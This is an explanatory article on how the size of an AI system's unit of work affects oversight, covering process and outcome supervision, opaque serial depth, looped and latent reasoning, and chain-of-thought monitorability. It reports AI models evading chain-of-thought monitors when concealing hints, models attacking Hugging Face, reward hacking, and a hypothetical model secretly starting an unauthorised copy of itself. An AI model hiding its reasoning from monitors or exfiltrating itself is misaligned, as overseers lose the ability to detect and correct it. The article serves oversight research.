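# Step size in AI systems: how the size of each unit of work affects oversight and capability

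## What a step is and why its size might matter

A step is the work an AI system does before something outside it can read, reject or redirect that work, and step size is the amount of work in a step. A step can be a single word of text, a line of reasoning, one command to a computer, or several hours of work that end in a report. Designers choose the step size, sometimes by default and without noticing. The choice affects how well people can check the work, how much optimization happens between checks, and how much the system gets done for a given amount of money and time.

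The question has become practical as AI systems run for longer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve every action once AI systems carry out long, complex chains of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

### From tokens to actions

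A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives out a probability for every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A small program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the result. Each run (a "forward pass") yields one token. The probability of a whole answer $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to a prompt $c$ is therefore a product of one-token probabilities,

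$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

and a four-page answer is the same operation a few thousand times over.

Models do better on many hard problems when they write out intermediate work before answering, and developers now train them to do so. This intermediate text is called the model's chain of thought. A reader can divide it into reasoning steps, such as the lines of a calculation, though the choice of boundaries is partly subjective.

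A chain of thought changes nothing outside the conversation. To act outside it, a model needs a scaffold, the program that feeds it context, runs its actions and decides when it stops. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) list the minimum that a scaffold, which they call a harness, must define: the standing instructions, the available actions, the format of results, and the rules for what stays in the model's context and when to stop. The model writes a request in a format the scaffold recognises, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A model inside this loop is an agent. An action is anything it does outside its own text, such as querying a database, running a program or sending an email.

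*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) treats an agent's run as a sequence of discrete steps, each with a type, an input and an output, and describes runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. Under this definition, a call to the model, a call to a tool and a handover to another agent each count as one step, even though the handover may start an afternoon's work. A step count therefore means little without knowing how much work each step includes.

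The overseer is the person, model or program that judges the steps. A checkpoint is a point at which the overseer can inspect the work and stop or change it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a pause at a fixed place in the workflow that happens however good the agent's output looks. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system in which an agent must review its results before reporting to the user once a session has passed 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of execution. Both limits are adjustable. Because the agent does the review itself, it is not a checkpoint as defined here. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns about arrangements of this kind, in which one system acts and also supplies the explanation and the validation.

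### One job, cut five ways

Suppose a company with 1,200 employees asks an agent to move its payroll records from an old database to a new one before Friday's pay run. The two databases differ in small ways. The old one stores monthly salaries, while the new one stores annual salaries. The old one also stores bank account numbers as text, and some begin with a zero. The agent has to read the old tables, convert the fields, copy the records, compare totals, point the payroll program at the new database and delete the old copy. This example and the counts below are invented.

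| Unit of delivery | What the overseer sees | Units in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The next piece of a command, such as "DELETE" | 40,000 |
| Reasoning step | "Old salaries are monthly, so multiply by 12" | 600 |
| Action | One command and its result, such as creating the new bank-details table | 80 |
| Subtask | "Salaries converted, totals match", with the converted table attached | 6 |
| Whole plan | A one-page plan, and after that the finished database | 1 |

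In the table, a subtask is a part of the job with its own instructions and result. Suppose the agent mistakenly sets up the new bank-details column to hold numbers instead of text, so every leading zero disappears. An overseer who approves one token at a time sees the word "INTEGER" but can't judge it without the rest of the command. The chain of thought may never mention the column type. An overseer who reviews each action sees the whole faulty command, which is short enough to read easily. An overseer who reviews the subtask's result sees that the salary totals match, but those totals don't show whether the bank details are correct. An overseer who approves the plan reads "copy bank details", finds nothing wrong, and learns of the problem on Friday when payments bounce, by which time the old copy is gone.

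So the best unit for this fault is somewhere in the middle. Checking every token would also take far too long. At two seconds a token, the overseer would need 22 hours, whereas spending a minute on each action would take 80 minutes.

### Four things that can be small or large

People who recommend small steps may mean that the overseer receives little text at a time, that little computation goes into that text, that it has little effect in the world, or that the optimization horizon is short, meaning that the rewards used to train a step come at most a few steps later. It is easy to shrink one of these without changing the others.

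The length of a step's text doesn't reliably indicate the size of its effect. A command of a few tokens that deletes the old payroll table may destroy the only correct copy of the bank details, while a 30-page migration plan changes nothing until someone carries it out. An action may also continue after the agent has moved on to other work. For example, if the agent uses one line to start a script that runs all night, the log records a single step.

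The length of a step's text also doesn't show how much computation produced it. The agent might answer "yes" when asked whether the copy is complete, either after a single forward pass or after an hour of reasoning that the overseer never receives. Even a single pass contains computation that nobody reads. Researchers measure it by its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation with no readable intermediate result.

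The optimization horizon is the hardest to see from outside, because it belongs to the system's training history. Write $r_t$ for the reward attached to step $t$. Training with horizon $h$ pushes step $t$ towards whatever raises

$$r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_{t+h}.$$

With $h=0$, only the rating of the step itself counts. Suppose developers reward the payroll agent only once, when Friday's pay run balances. If the job has 80 actions and the reward arrives with the last, the first query is reinforced according to a result 79 actions later. The two training schemes could produce agents that show an overseer the same 80 commands, even though training selected those commands by different criteria. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, is an extreme case. It makes one move at a time, and a step could hardly be smaller or easier to record, but its training shapes each move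 by the reward predicted for the rest of the game.

### Where the idea comes from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an early case for small steps in a 2014 essay, preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. The essay describes a hypothetical agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of each decision.

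Christiano proposes avoiding the cap by making the decisions smaller, with Hugh judging "at a very low level of detail". In chess, Hugh would rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, and the final move would emerge from those choices. Because Arthur only predicts Hugh's ratings, Arthur could make billions of tiny decisions a second, each as good as if Hugh had thought hard about it. The whole system could then be much smarter than Hugh.

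Steps can only be so small if the machine has to check each one against Hugh's approval. Working out whether Hugh would approve of moving a number between two registers in a processor requires moving numbers between registers, and checking those moves would require more moves, without end. Christiano also concedes that an agent built out of parts that each follow Hugh's approval may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, though he counts this as an advantage. This is useful for getting work done, but it is a problem for auditability, meaning how well an overseer can find out what was done and why, because Hugh could approve of every part and still not be able to explain the result.

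The best-known version of this idea comes from Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation then building an AI research assistant. In 2022 they described a spectrum of machine learning systems, from process-based systems, which use "human-understandable task decompositions" and direct supervision of the reasoning steps, to outcome-based systems, which developers optimize end to end by supervising only final results. Feedback on each step is called process supervision, and feedback on the result alone is called outcome supervision. Engineers' confidence that the James Webb Space Telescope would unfold correctly was an example of trust in a process. They had no earlier launches of the same telescope to go on, but they understood the deployment plan and its modules.

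Most real systems fall between the process and outcome ends, and Ought gives several examples. A question-answering system at the process end has separate networks that turn questions into searches, search results into extracts, and long answers into short ones. Each network learns from human demonstrations of its own small task. At the outcome end, a single network learns to map questions to answers. In between, developers keep the separate networks but let the search strategy shift towards queries that lead to highly rated final answers. A neural network is never wholly at the process end, because training adjusts the numbers inside each layer to make the whole network work well.

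Ought gives two reasons for preferring process to outcomes. Some tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, don't produce outcomes soon enough to train on. When outcomes are available, a capable enough system will find ways to score well that its designers never intended. To benefit from a focus on process, designers must break long tasks into short ones that make sense independently. This is called factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem through many small pieces of thinking, each with limited context.

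The same essay also describes an opposing pressure. Once a team tracks a global metric, it can nearly always improve that metric by training through all the modules at once, after which the modules no longer do what their labels describe. Ought hoped that process-based systems might resist this pressure if their maintainers rejected changes that blurred the components' roles. A reader commenting on the post doubted it, asking why maintainers would insist on such a rule when dropping it would improve the metric. Developments since then have mostly supported that doubt. In 2022 Ought could still write that most software used machine learning only for small, fairly interpretable steps. In the agents that Kaptein and colleagues describe, a language model chooses the actions, their order and their number as it runs.

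Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, also argued for process-based supervision, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, at first took the proposal to be a way of limiting the black-box computation between one readable output and the next. After a comment thread of some 7,000 words Byrnes concluded that Karnofsky meant something else. On this reading, the system may think for five hours with nobody watching, provided it has no internet access or human contact while it does so. Then it proposes a step, say an email. Overseers audit a sample of such proposals before anyone carries them out, and each audit changes the model only through what it did since its previous proposal. What the email brings about never feeds back into training. (The scheme now also goes by the name MONA.)

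Ought's version of process-based supervision limits the hidden computation in each step, while Karnofsky's, as Byrnes reads it, allows any amount of hidden computation but limits the optimization horizon to a single step. Byrnes granted that Karnofsky's version addresses one real danger, that training rewards small grabs for power or resources that overseers fail to notice, and so encourages larger ones. But each proposal still comes from a black-box process, and Byrnes expected the loss of capability to be very large. Limiting hidden computation as well would ease most of Byrnes's fears about a sudden betrayal, though Byrnes would then doubt that the system could do much of use. Byrnes was assuming a future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, and warned that the conclusions might not apply to language models, so they are weak evidence about present agents.

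Step size matters even for a system that learns by copying people. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky describes Soares's view that the less finely an AI copies a human, the more its training resembles trial and error on outcomes. On this view, the AI's products would be human-like, but it might reach them through "very alien intermediate steps". For example, a payroll agent that learns to reproduce only an administrator's finished database has much more room for strange methods than one that learns to reproduce the administrator's every command.

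### What would have to be true

The case for small steps rests on three claims, and experiments could show any of them to be false.

One claim is that, for the same effort, an overseer finds more of the faults in a piece of work when it arrives in smaller units. A test would give comparable overseers the same flawed work, in large units for some and small units for others, and count the faults they find per hour. The claim fails if the overseers given small units do no better. It might well fail where judging a step takes knowledge of the whole project. Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier about the tempering temperature of its steel. An auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell whether the question is useful or a waste of time. A fault may also lie in the combination of steps. Kaptein and colleagues point out that reading a database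 and sending an email are each harmless alone, but doing one after the other can leak data. The overseer may also tire, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* lists habituation, fatigue and superficial consent among the results of constant approval requests.

Smaller steps are also supposed to leave less room for optimization, though this claim is less intuitive. Between two checkpoints, a system can generate options, compare them and discard most, and training can reinforce whichever stretch of behaviour scored best. Limiting this is supposed to reduce reward hacking, which is earning high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. The claim would be wrong if two otherwise identical systems, at equal task performance, hacked their rewards equally often whatever the distance between checks. It is already doubtful where only the units of text get smaller. If an overseer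 reads all 600 reasoning steps of the payroll job but training still rewards only Friday's result, the optimization horizon is just as long. Rewarding the system for passing each check creates another problem, because training then favours steps that look good to the overseer, including steps that look better than they are.

The third claim is that small steps reduce capability somewhat. Ought accepts this for any single metric, on which a team could "almost always do better through end-to-end training", and cites computer vision and language processing, where structured systems performed much worse than end-to-end ones. The claim could be wrong in either direction. Small steps might not reduce capability at all, or might even improve it, as written-out reasoning often does, in which case there is no trade-off to manage. Or they might reduce it so much that the system can no longer do anything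 worth overseeing, as Byrnes feared would happen with the scheme. Large steps also create work that is easy to leave out of the comparison. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that reducing supervision shifts the work of verification to other stages. Someone still has to settle the agent's authority beforehand, and afterwards validate the result and repair what went wrong. In the payroll case, the comparison should include the hours spent on Friday tracing bounced payments as well as the 80 minutes of review that the company skipped.

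## How much reasoning fits between two readable tokens

An overseer could in principle read every token a language model writes, but not the computation that goes into choosing each one. In the standard design, the way the network passes information along limits how much computation can go into each choice. Much of the case for monitoring chains of thought depends on that limit being low.

### Why there is a ceiling

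Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the text, and revises these lists in a fixed series of layers, usually several dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small feedforward network then revises each list separately. Each layer reads only the output of the layer below it, so information can move to later tokens as it moves up through the layers, but it can't move back down.

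This limits serial computation, in which each operation needs the result of the one before. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of such operations can run through only 60 layers before the pass ends. The model can do a vast number of operations in parallel within each layer, but that doesn't make the chain longer. To continue the chain, the model has to pick a token at the top layer, add it to the text and feed it into the bottom layer on the next pass. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore go through the text.

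Suppose five people sit in five numbered chairs, a list of instructions moves them around ("1 and 4 swap", "everyone moves one to the left"), and a model must say who ends up in chair 2. The obvious method is to follow the list from start to finish, since each seating depends on the previous one. If the model writes down the seating after every instruction, it has little to do for each token, but if it must answer at once, it has to process the whole list within its layers.

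### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied transformers that read $n$ tokens and write $t(n)$ more before answering. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that such transformers can solve, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ the set that a simple step-by-step computer (a Turing machine) can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. They proved that

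$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{TIME}\big(t(n)^2+n^2\big),$$

with some logarithmic factors left out on the right. Each written token buys at least one step of ordinary serial computation, and the total can't exceed roughly the square of the text's length.

A transformer that writes nothing before answering can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve however long the input is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought place them in this class. The chair problem almost certainly lies outside it, as does the problem of deciding whether a driver can get from A to B in a network of one-way streets. Neither is certain, because the proofs rest on conjectures in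 complexity theory that most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

Writing about $\log n$ tokens, or about 20 for an input of length one million, hardly helps, because there are so few possible texts of that length that a circuit could try them all in parallel. Writing $n$ tokens is enough to solve the chairs problem and any other problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve. If the number of written tokens can grow as any fixed power of $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

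Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Their proof takes any circuit with $T$ logic gates and builds a transformer of fixed depth that imitates it by writing $T$ tokens, one for the output of each gate. To produce each token, attention fetches the two earlier values that the gate needs, and the feedforward network combines them. The new token then enters at the bottom of the network, so the next pass can use every layer to build on it.

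They also trained small transformers on the chair problem. Some learned from the final answer alone, and others learned to write out every intermediate seating. Because written steps also give a model more information to learn from, a control group received the intermediate seatings as training targets but couldn't write them down and read them back. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five chairs. With them, all but the very shallowest models could learn the task. On addition modulo 7, which splits easily into parallel parts, shallow models in the control group handled reasonably long inputs.

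These theorems fix the number of layers and let the input grow without limit. Real inputs are finite, so the theorems don't rule out solving such problems at practical lengths. The chair problem can also be solved faster by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, all at the same time. Each round halves the list, so 19 rounds deal with half a million instructions. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that transformers can do this kind of computation. By its calculation, 32 layers are enough for any problem of the chair type on up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for 440,000. These figures guarantee that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In the paper's experiments, though, the depth that models needed closely followed the theory. A deep model therefore can't carry out an unlimited chain of hidden reasoning between two tokens,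 but it can solve many problems of everyday length that way.

### Measuring the longest unreadable chain

Counting layers gives only a rough idea of this room, since designs differ in what a layer contains. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, borrow a sharper measure from circuit theory. They rewrite the network as a circuit of simple gates, each of which takes at most two numbers. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from an input to an output. Many circuits compute the same function $f_\theta$, so they define the network's depth by the shallowest:

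$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\text{ in }C}\ \mathrm{length}(P).$$

Here $C$ ranges over circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters, and $P$ ranges over the paths in a circuit. Without the size limit, a gigantic table listing the output for every possible input would count as a circuit. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch of computation between one point that a person can read, such as a written token, and the next.

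A tiny network shows how the counting works. It has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit does one multiplication and one replacement, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies (1), adds four numbers in pairs (2) and replaces (1), for a depth of 4.
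- The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Units in the same layer work at the same time, so widening a layer adds depth only by making its sums longer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same method to estimate the depth of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They got 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Longer contexts add little depth. For the largest model the formula is $11{,}322+20\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context, so a context of 131,072 tokens accounts for only 340 of the total.

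These figures are upper bounds, because nobody can search through all equivalent circuits for the shallowest. The group's automatic calculator takes seconds rather than the hours needed by hand, but its bounds are about 28% higher. For a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only part of the network, it gave 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The group's conclusion that such models probably have less depth now looks doubtful, because the calculator gives 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which uses its whole network for every token.

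The result depends far more on which points count as readable. To decide whether a point is readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, or asking what training pushed the point to be. A point that training shaped to imitate human writing is a good candidate for being readable.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a rule meant for developers to apply before they train a model. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions. Training on human-made material must have taught the model to produce ordinary text, code or images there. Developers must not have added symbols that have no human meaning. Later training must not have made the tokens encode some other kind of data. The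 rule is deliberately generous, so a chain of thought that further training has garbled still qualifies. It does not test whether the text reflects the reasoning that mattered.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of $d$ numbers and a context of $S$ tokens, Redwood's version comes to roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big).$$

The logarithms come from sums, because adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up. Each layer contains four sums whose length grows with the width $d$ and one that runs over the context. In a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 ($2^{13}$) and a context of 131,072 tokens ($2^{17}$), each layer contributes $52+17+17=86$, for a total of 5,160.

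For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the 1,954 that Sheffield and colleagues reach by a detailed count. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give 4,490 for the same model, more than twice as high, mainly because Redwood allows more computation in a single gate. Depths are therefore comparable only when they are calculated by the same rules.

### Wider, looped and latent models

The table shows what happens to the 60-layer model when its designers change one thing at a time.

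| Change | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Width doubled to 16,384 | 60 × 90 | 5,400 |
| All layers run twice for each token | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

Doubling the width makes the model far more expensive and adds under 5% to its depth. Developers have scaled models roughly this way so far. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open models has grown with about the fourth root of the number of parameters in use, and that it would double every three to four years at the historical pace of investment. They know of no open model that uses a written chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000.

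A looped transformer sends its hidden states through some or all of its layers several times before it picks a token, which deepens the computation without adding parameters. Designers have a good theoretical reason to want this, because extra depth helps much more than extra width or extra written steps on problems like the chairs. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025), a formal comparison of the two methods, finds that loops suit work that can proceed in parallel, while a chain of thought is inherently sequential. Two loops double the depth and eight multiply it by eight, so no sharp line separates a modest looped model from a very opaque one. In one variant, the loops share their store of earlier hidden states, so a hidden chain of computation can continue from token to token and the depth grows with the length of the text.

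Latent reasoning removes readable tokens from the chain of thought. In COCONUT, an experimental design from Meta, the model feeds its final hidden state back into the bottom layer after each pass of thinking, instead of picking a token. A thousand such steps form a single unreadable chain, a thousand times as deep as one pass. Designers try this because a hidden state can hold far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 262,144 entries carries at most 18 bits, whereas a hidden state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each holds 131,072 bits, nearly all of which the model discards whenever it writes a token.

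The measure is also sometimes wrong, and Sheffield and colleagues describe one such error. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers. This adds 200 to the measured depth of each of its 61 layers, or 12,200 in total, even though the routine is too simple to conceal any reasoning. An error that large would matter in a comparison of two ordinary transformers, but not much beside the factor of 1,000 in the last row of the table.

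### DiffusionGemma

The amount of reasoning that fits between two readable tokens depends heavily on what counts as "readable", and Google's DiffusionGemma is a clear example. The model starts with 256 random tokens and revises all of them at once, rather than writing from left to right. It repeats this for up to 48 rounds, until the text makes sense. Each round passes to the next the current draft, which anybody can read, and a vector for each position that blends the tokens the model is considering there.

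*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates the model's depth under two assumptions. If the vectors are unreadable, all 48 rounds form one opaque chain with a depth of 608,016. That is 28.6 times the depth of the ordinary Gemma 4 model that Google adapted to make DiffusionGemma, which is 21,235. If the vectors are readable, each round counts separately and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. The higher figure is a worst case, since DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

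Engels and colleagues then tested whether the vectors count as readable. When they kept only the tokens in each vector to which the model gave a probability above 3%, its scores on coding, mathematics and science questions stayed the same, so the model doesn't need anything else in the vectors for those tasks. To identify these tokens, they ran the model on 800 prompts from real users. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% of the tokens matched the final text at that position or a nearby one, or were close to it in meaning. Keeping the eight most likely tokens also preserved performance, but many of those were unrelated to the final text. Most of the unrelated tokens are probably noise, because the alternatives have little effect once the model is nearly certain of a word, though the researchers can't rule out that they carry some information.

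Monitors that read the two models' answers did about equally well on both. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test answers filled many canvases, and between canvases DiffusionGemma works in sequence like any other model. Within one canvas, it can use a token and then overwrite it. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a number sequence and to replace a final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and then swapped in the word, so the finished text didn't show the digit that explains the calculation.

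On this evidence, 1.1 is the better figure for DiffusionGemma, provided that the overseer keeps the intermediate drafts. Reading them all would mean reading 12 to 16 times as much text. The model still counts as high-depth under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, because its vectors aren't ordinary text. Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that methods for decoding such vectors will keep working as models grow. Engels and colleagues warn that the vectors could become much more opaque if developers trained heavily on outcomes.

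### What models do without writing anything down

Depth limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but it takes experiments to find out how models use that capacity. In the best-known example, from 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, its hidden states contained representations of possible last words, including "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". The model had planned the last word several words ahead without writing anything about the plan in the text. Later passes can read such a plan through attention, but they can't extend it indefinitely because each look back uses up a layer.

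*Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) estimated how long a task models can complete without written reasoning, measuring length by the time a person would need. Engels and colleagues cite it as evidence that recent models can complete longer tasks this way. They also cite findings that recent models can combine several facts in a single pass, and that some do better at mathematics when allowed to write meaningless filler before the answer. Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but doesn't lengthen its chain of sequential steps, so the gain must come from the extra parallel computation. In 2022, by contrast, researchers found that letting a model write a row of dots did not improve its answers.

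Direct measurements like these come closer to what an overseer wants to know than a depth figure does, but they are harder to trust. A model that fails without a chain of thought may be unable to do the task, or it may have the ability but not use it. Sheffield and colleagues point out that extra training to bring out the ability could create it instead. Overseers also cannot take these measurements until the model exists.

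A developer has some control over how much a model writes. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model does less per token but writes more tokens, and it uses more computation overall, so the developer pays more for smaller steps. Length affects monitorability enough that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its model with a rival on this measure only at similar output lengths. Otherwise, a model that writes more would look more transparent for that reason alone.

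### GPT-6 Astra

These questions drew public attention in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Days earlier, the news site The Information had reported that part of the model used a looped design. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless". He recalled that when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July, investigators could piece together what happened partly because they could read the models' chains of thought. Others worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since a competitor might add more loops.

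Loops in a transformer add hidden computation before each token, but they needn't replace written reasoning. Astra writes chains of thought that OpenAI monitors, so it doesn't fit Kahn's description of a looped transformer, in which the final answer is the only readable output.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. The first statement is somewhat reassuring because it rules out anything like a thousand latent steps. But Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At the historical rate, even a doubling would have taken three or four years.

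In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in adversarial tests, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is consistent with the depth argument, since a model can complete a short enough task without writing out its reasoning.

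OpenAI's figures don't show whether the loops caused the decline, because Astra differs from Sol in much besides its architecture. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and so writes less, and this alone could make it harder to monitor. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran the most direct experiment on loops in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They used Ouro, a small open model whose number of loops the user can change. They gave it questions with a hint and checked whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the hint had decided the answer.

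When the smaller version of Ouro was asked to conceal the hint, going from four loops to eight cut the monitor's score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The score barely changed on the other five kinds of task. Differences in the model's accuracy didn't account for the drop. In a separate comparison, looped models were no harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

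This is modest evidence that extra loops can make a model harder to read, in some tasks and when it has a reason to hide something. The largest Ouro model has only 2.6 billion parameters, no other open model family could be tested the same way, and the logic set had only 50 questions. The result does not establish whether loops contributed to Astra's decline.

### Short answers that nobody can check

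The argument so far has assumed that an overseer who can read a token can also judge it. *Stopping unaligned LLMs is easy!*, an online post, bases a safety scheme on that assumption, in which a simpler model would check every token before it went back into the main model. The post argues that no single pass of the main model is capable enough to outwit the checker, so a plan to do so would have to develop in the text, where the checker would catch it early.

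A commenter objected that a superintelligent system asked for a cure might answer with a chemical formula only a few tokens long. No weaker model or person could tell from the formula whether the drug would do terrible harm years later. The post's author replied that this example breaks the scheme's assumption that a single pass can't produce a superintelligent result.

If the model wrote a hundred pages of chemistry before giving the formula, the overseer has those pages to check, even though the last line is short. If it gave the formula straight away, the ceiling on depth rules out a long search during that pass, such as simulating one molecule after another and improving on the best. But the ceiling doesn't rule out recall. Training may spend months of computation shaping a model's weights, and a shallow pass can then read off a result that took all of that computation to reach. Sheffield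 and colleagues deliberately leave training out of their depth count. Another commenter on the post pointed out that a single pass is already superhuman at one task, since even early language models were far better than people at predicting the next token.

Even a short answer can be highly selective. At 18 bits per token, 20 tokens can single out one of roughly $10^{108}$ possibilities. Whether anyone can check the choice depends on the problem. The prime factors of a large number are just as short as a drug's formula, but anyone with a computer can check the factors by multiplying them, while there is no such quick test for the drug's long-term effects.

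The objection therefore shows that reading every token is not enough to check a result. An overseer who receives only the drug's formula has to ask for the derivation or test the drug. The objection is weaker against the claim that long plans have to appear in the text. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a model that sets out to start an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company. The model would have to develop a strategy and revise it as things went wrong. This is serial work, and in a model with low opaque depth, much of it would appear in the chain of thought.

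## How accurately a step of a given size can be checked

Most experiments on checking steps use mathematics problems. A program can grade the final answer, but the reasoning before it still needs a judge, so researchers can compare a checker trained on every step with one trained only on final answers.

### Cutting, labelling and scoring

Someone first has to decide where each step ends. The usual rule, a crude one, is that a step ends at a line break. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line so that a program could split them. People then labelled the steps positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one. Neutral steps were valid but unhelpful, or subtly misleading.

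A separate language model, known as a process reward model, learned to predict these labels. After the last token of each step, it produces a probability that the step is correct. An outcome reward model learns only which solutions ended in the right answer, and produces one score for the whole solution. To rank solutions with the process reward model, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores:

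$$S=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n.$$

When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, the way it is divided into steps can change the result. If every step scores 0.98, a solution in 20 steps gets 0.67 and a solution in 5 steps gets 0.90, even if the two contain the same argument with different line breaks. The difference would disappear if larger steps got suitably lower scores. A step that does the work of four small ones would get $0.98^4$, or 0.92, and five such steps would again multiply to 0.67. But a reward model trained on steps of one length may not score steps of another length that consistently.

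Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that using the product of the step scores slightly penalises solutions with more steps. They also tried using the lowest step score, which avoids most of that penalty, and it picked a correct solution to 77.6% of problems, compared with 78.2% for the product. So the bias was minor in their experiment, where a single model wrote all the solutions in one format. It could be much larger in a comparison of two agents that divide their work differently.

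### Process supervision against outcome supervision

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) made the first careful comparison, using grade-school problems with whole-number answers. One copy of a 70-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate human solutions line by line, and another was rewarded when its final answer was right. Each copy wrote 96 solutions per problem and was graded on its most common answer. The error rates were nearly the same, 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for rewarding final answers, although imitation needed hundreds of tokens of human input per problem and rewarding final answers needed only one to four.

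Human raters also checked the reasoning in 200 correctly answered problems for each model. They found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitator's solutions and 19.8% of the other copy's. In one of these, about how many face masks a man uses every two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer, 12.

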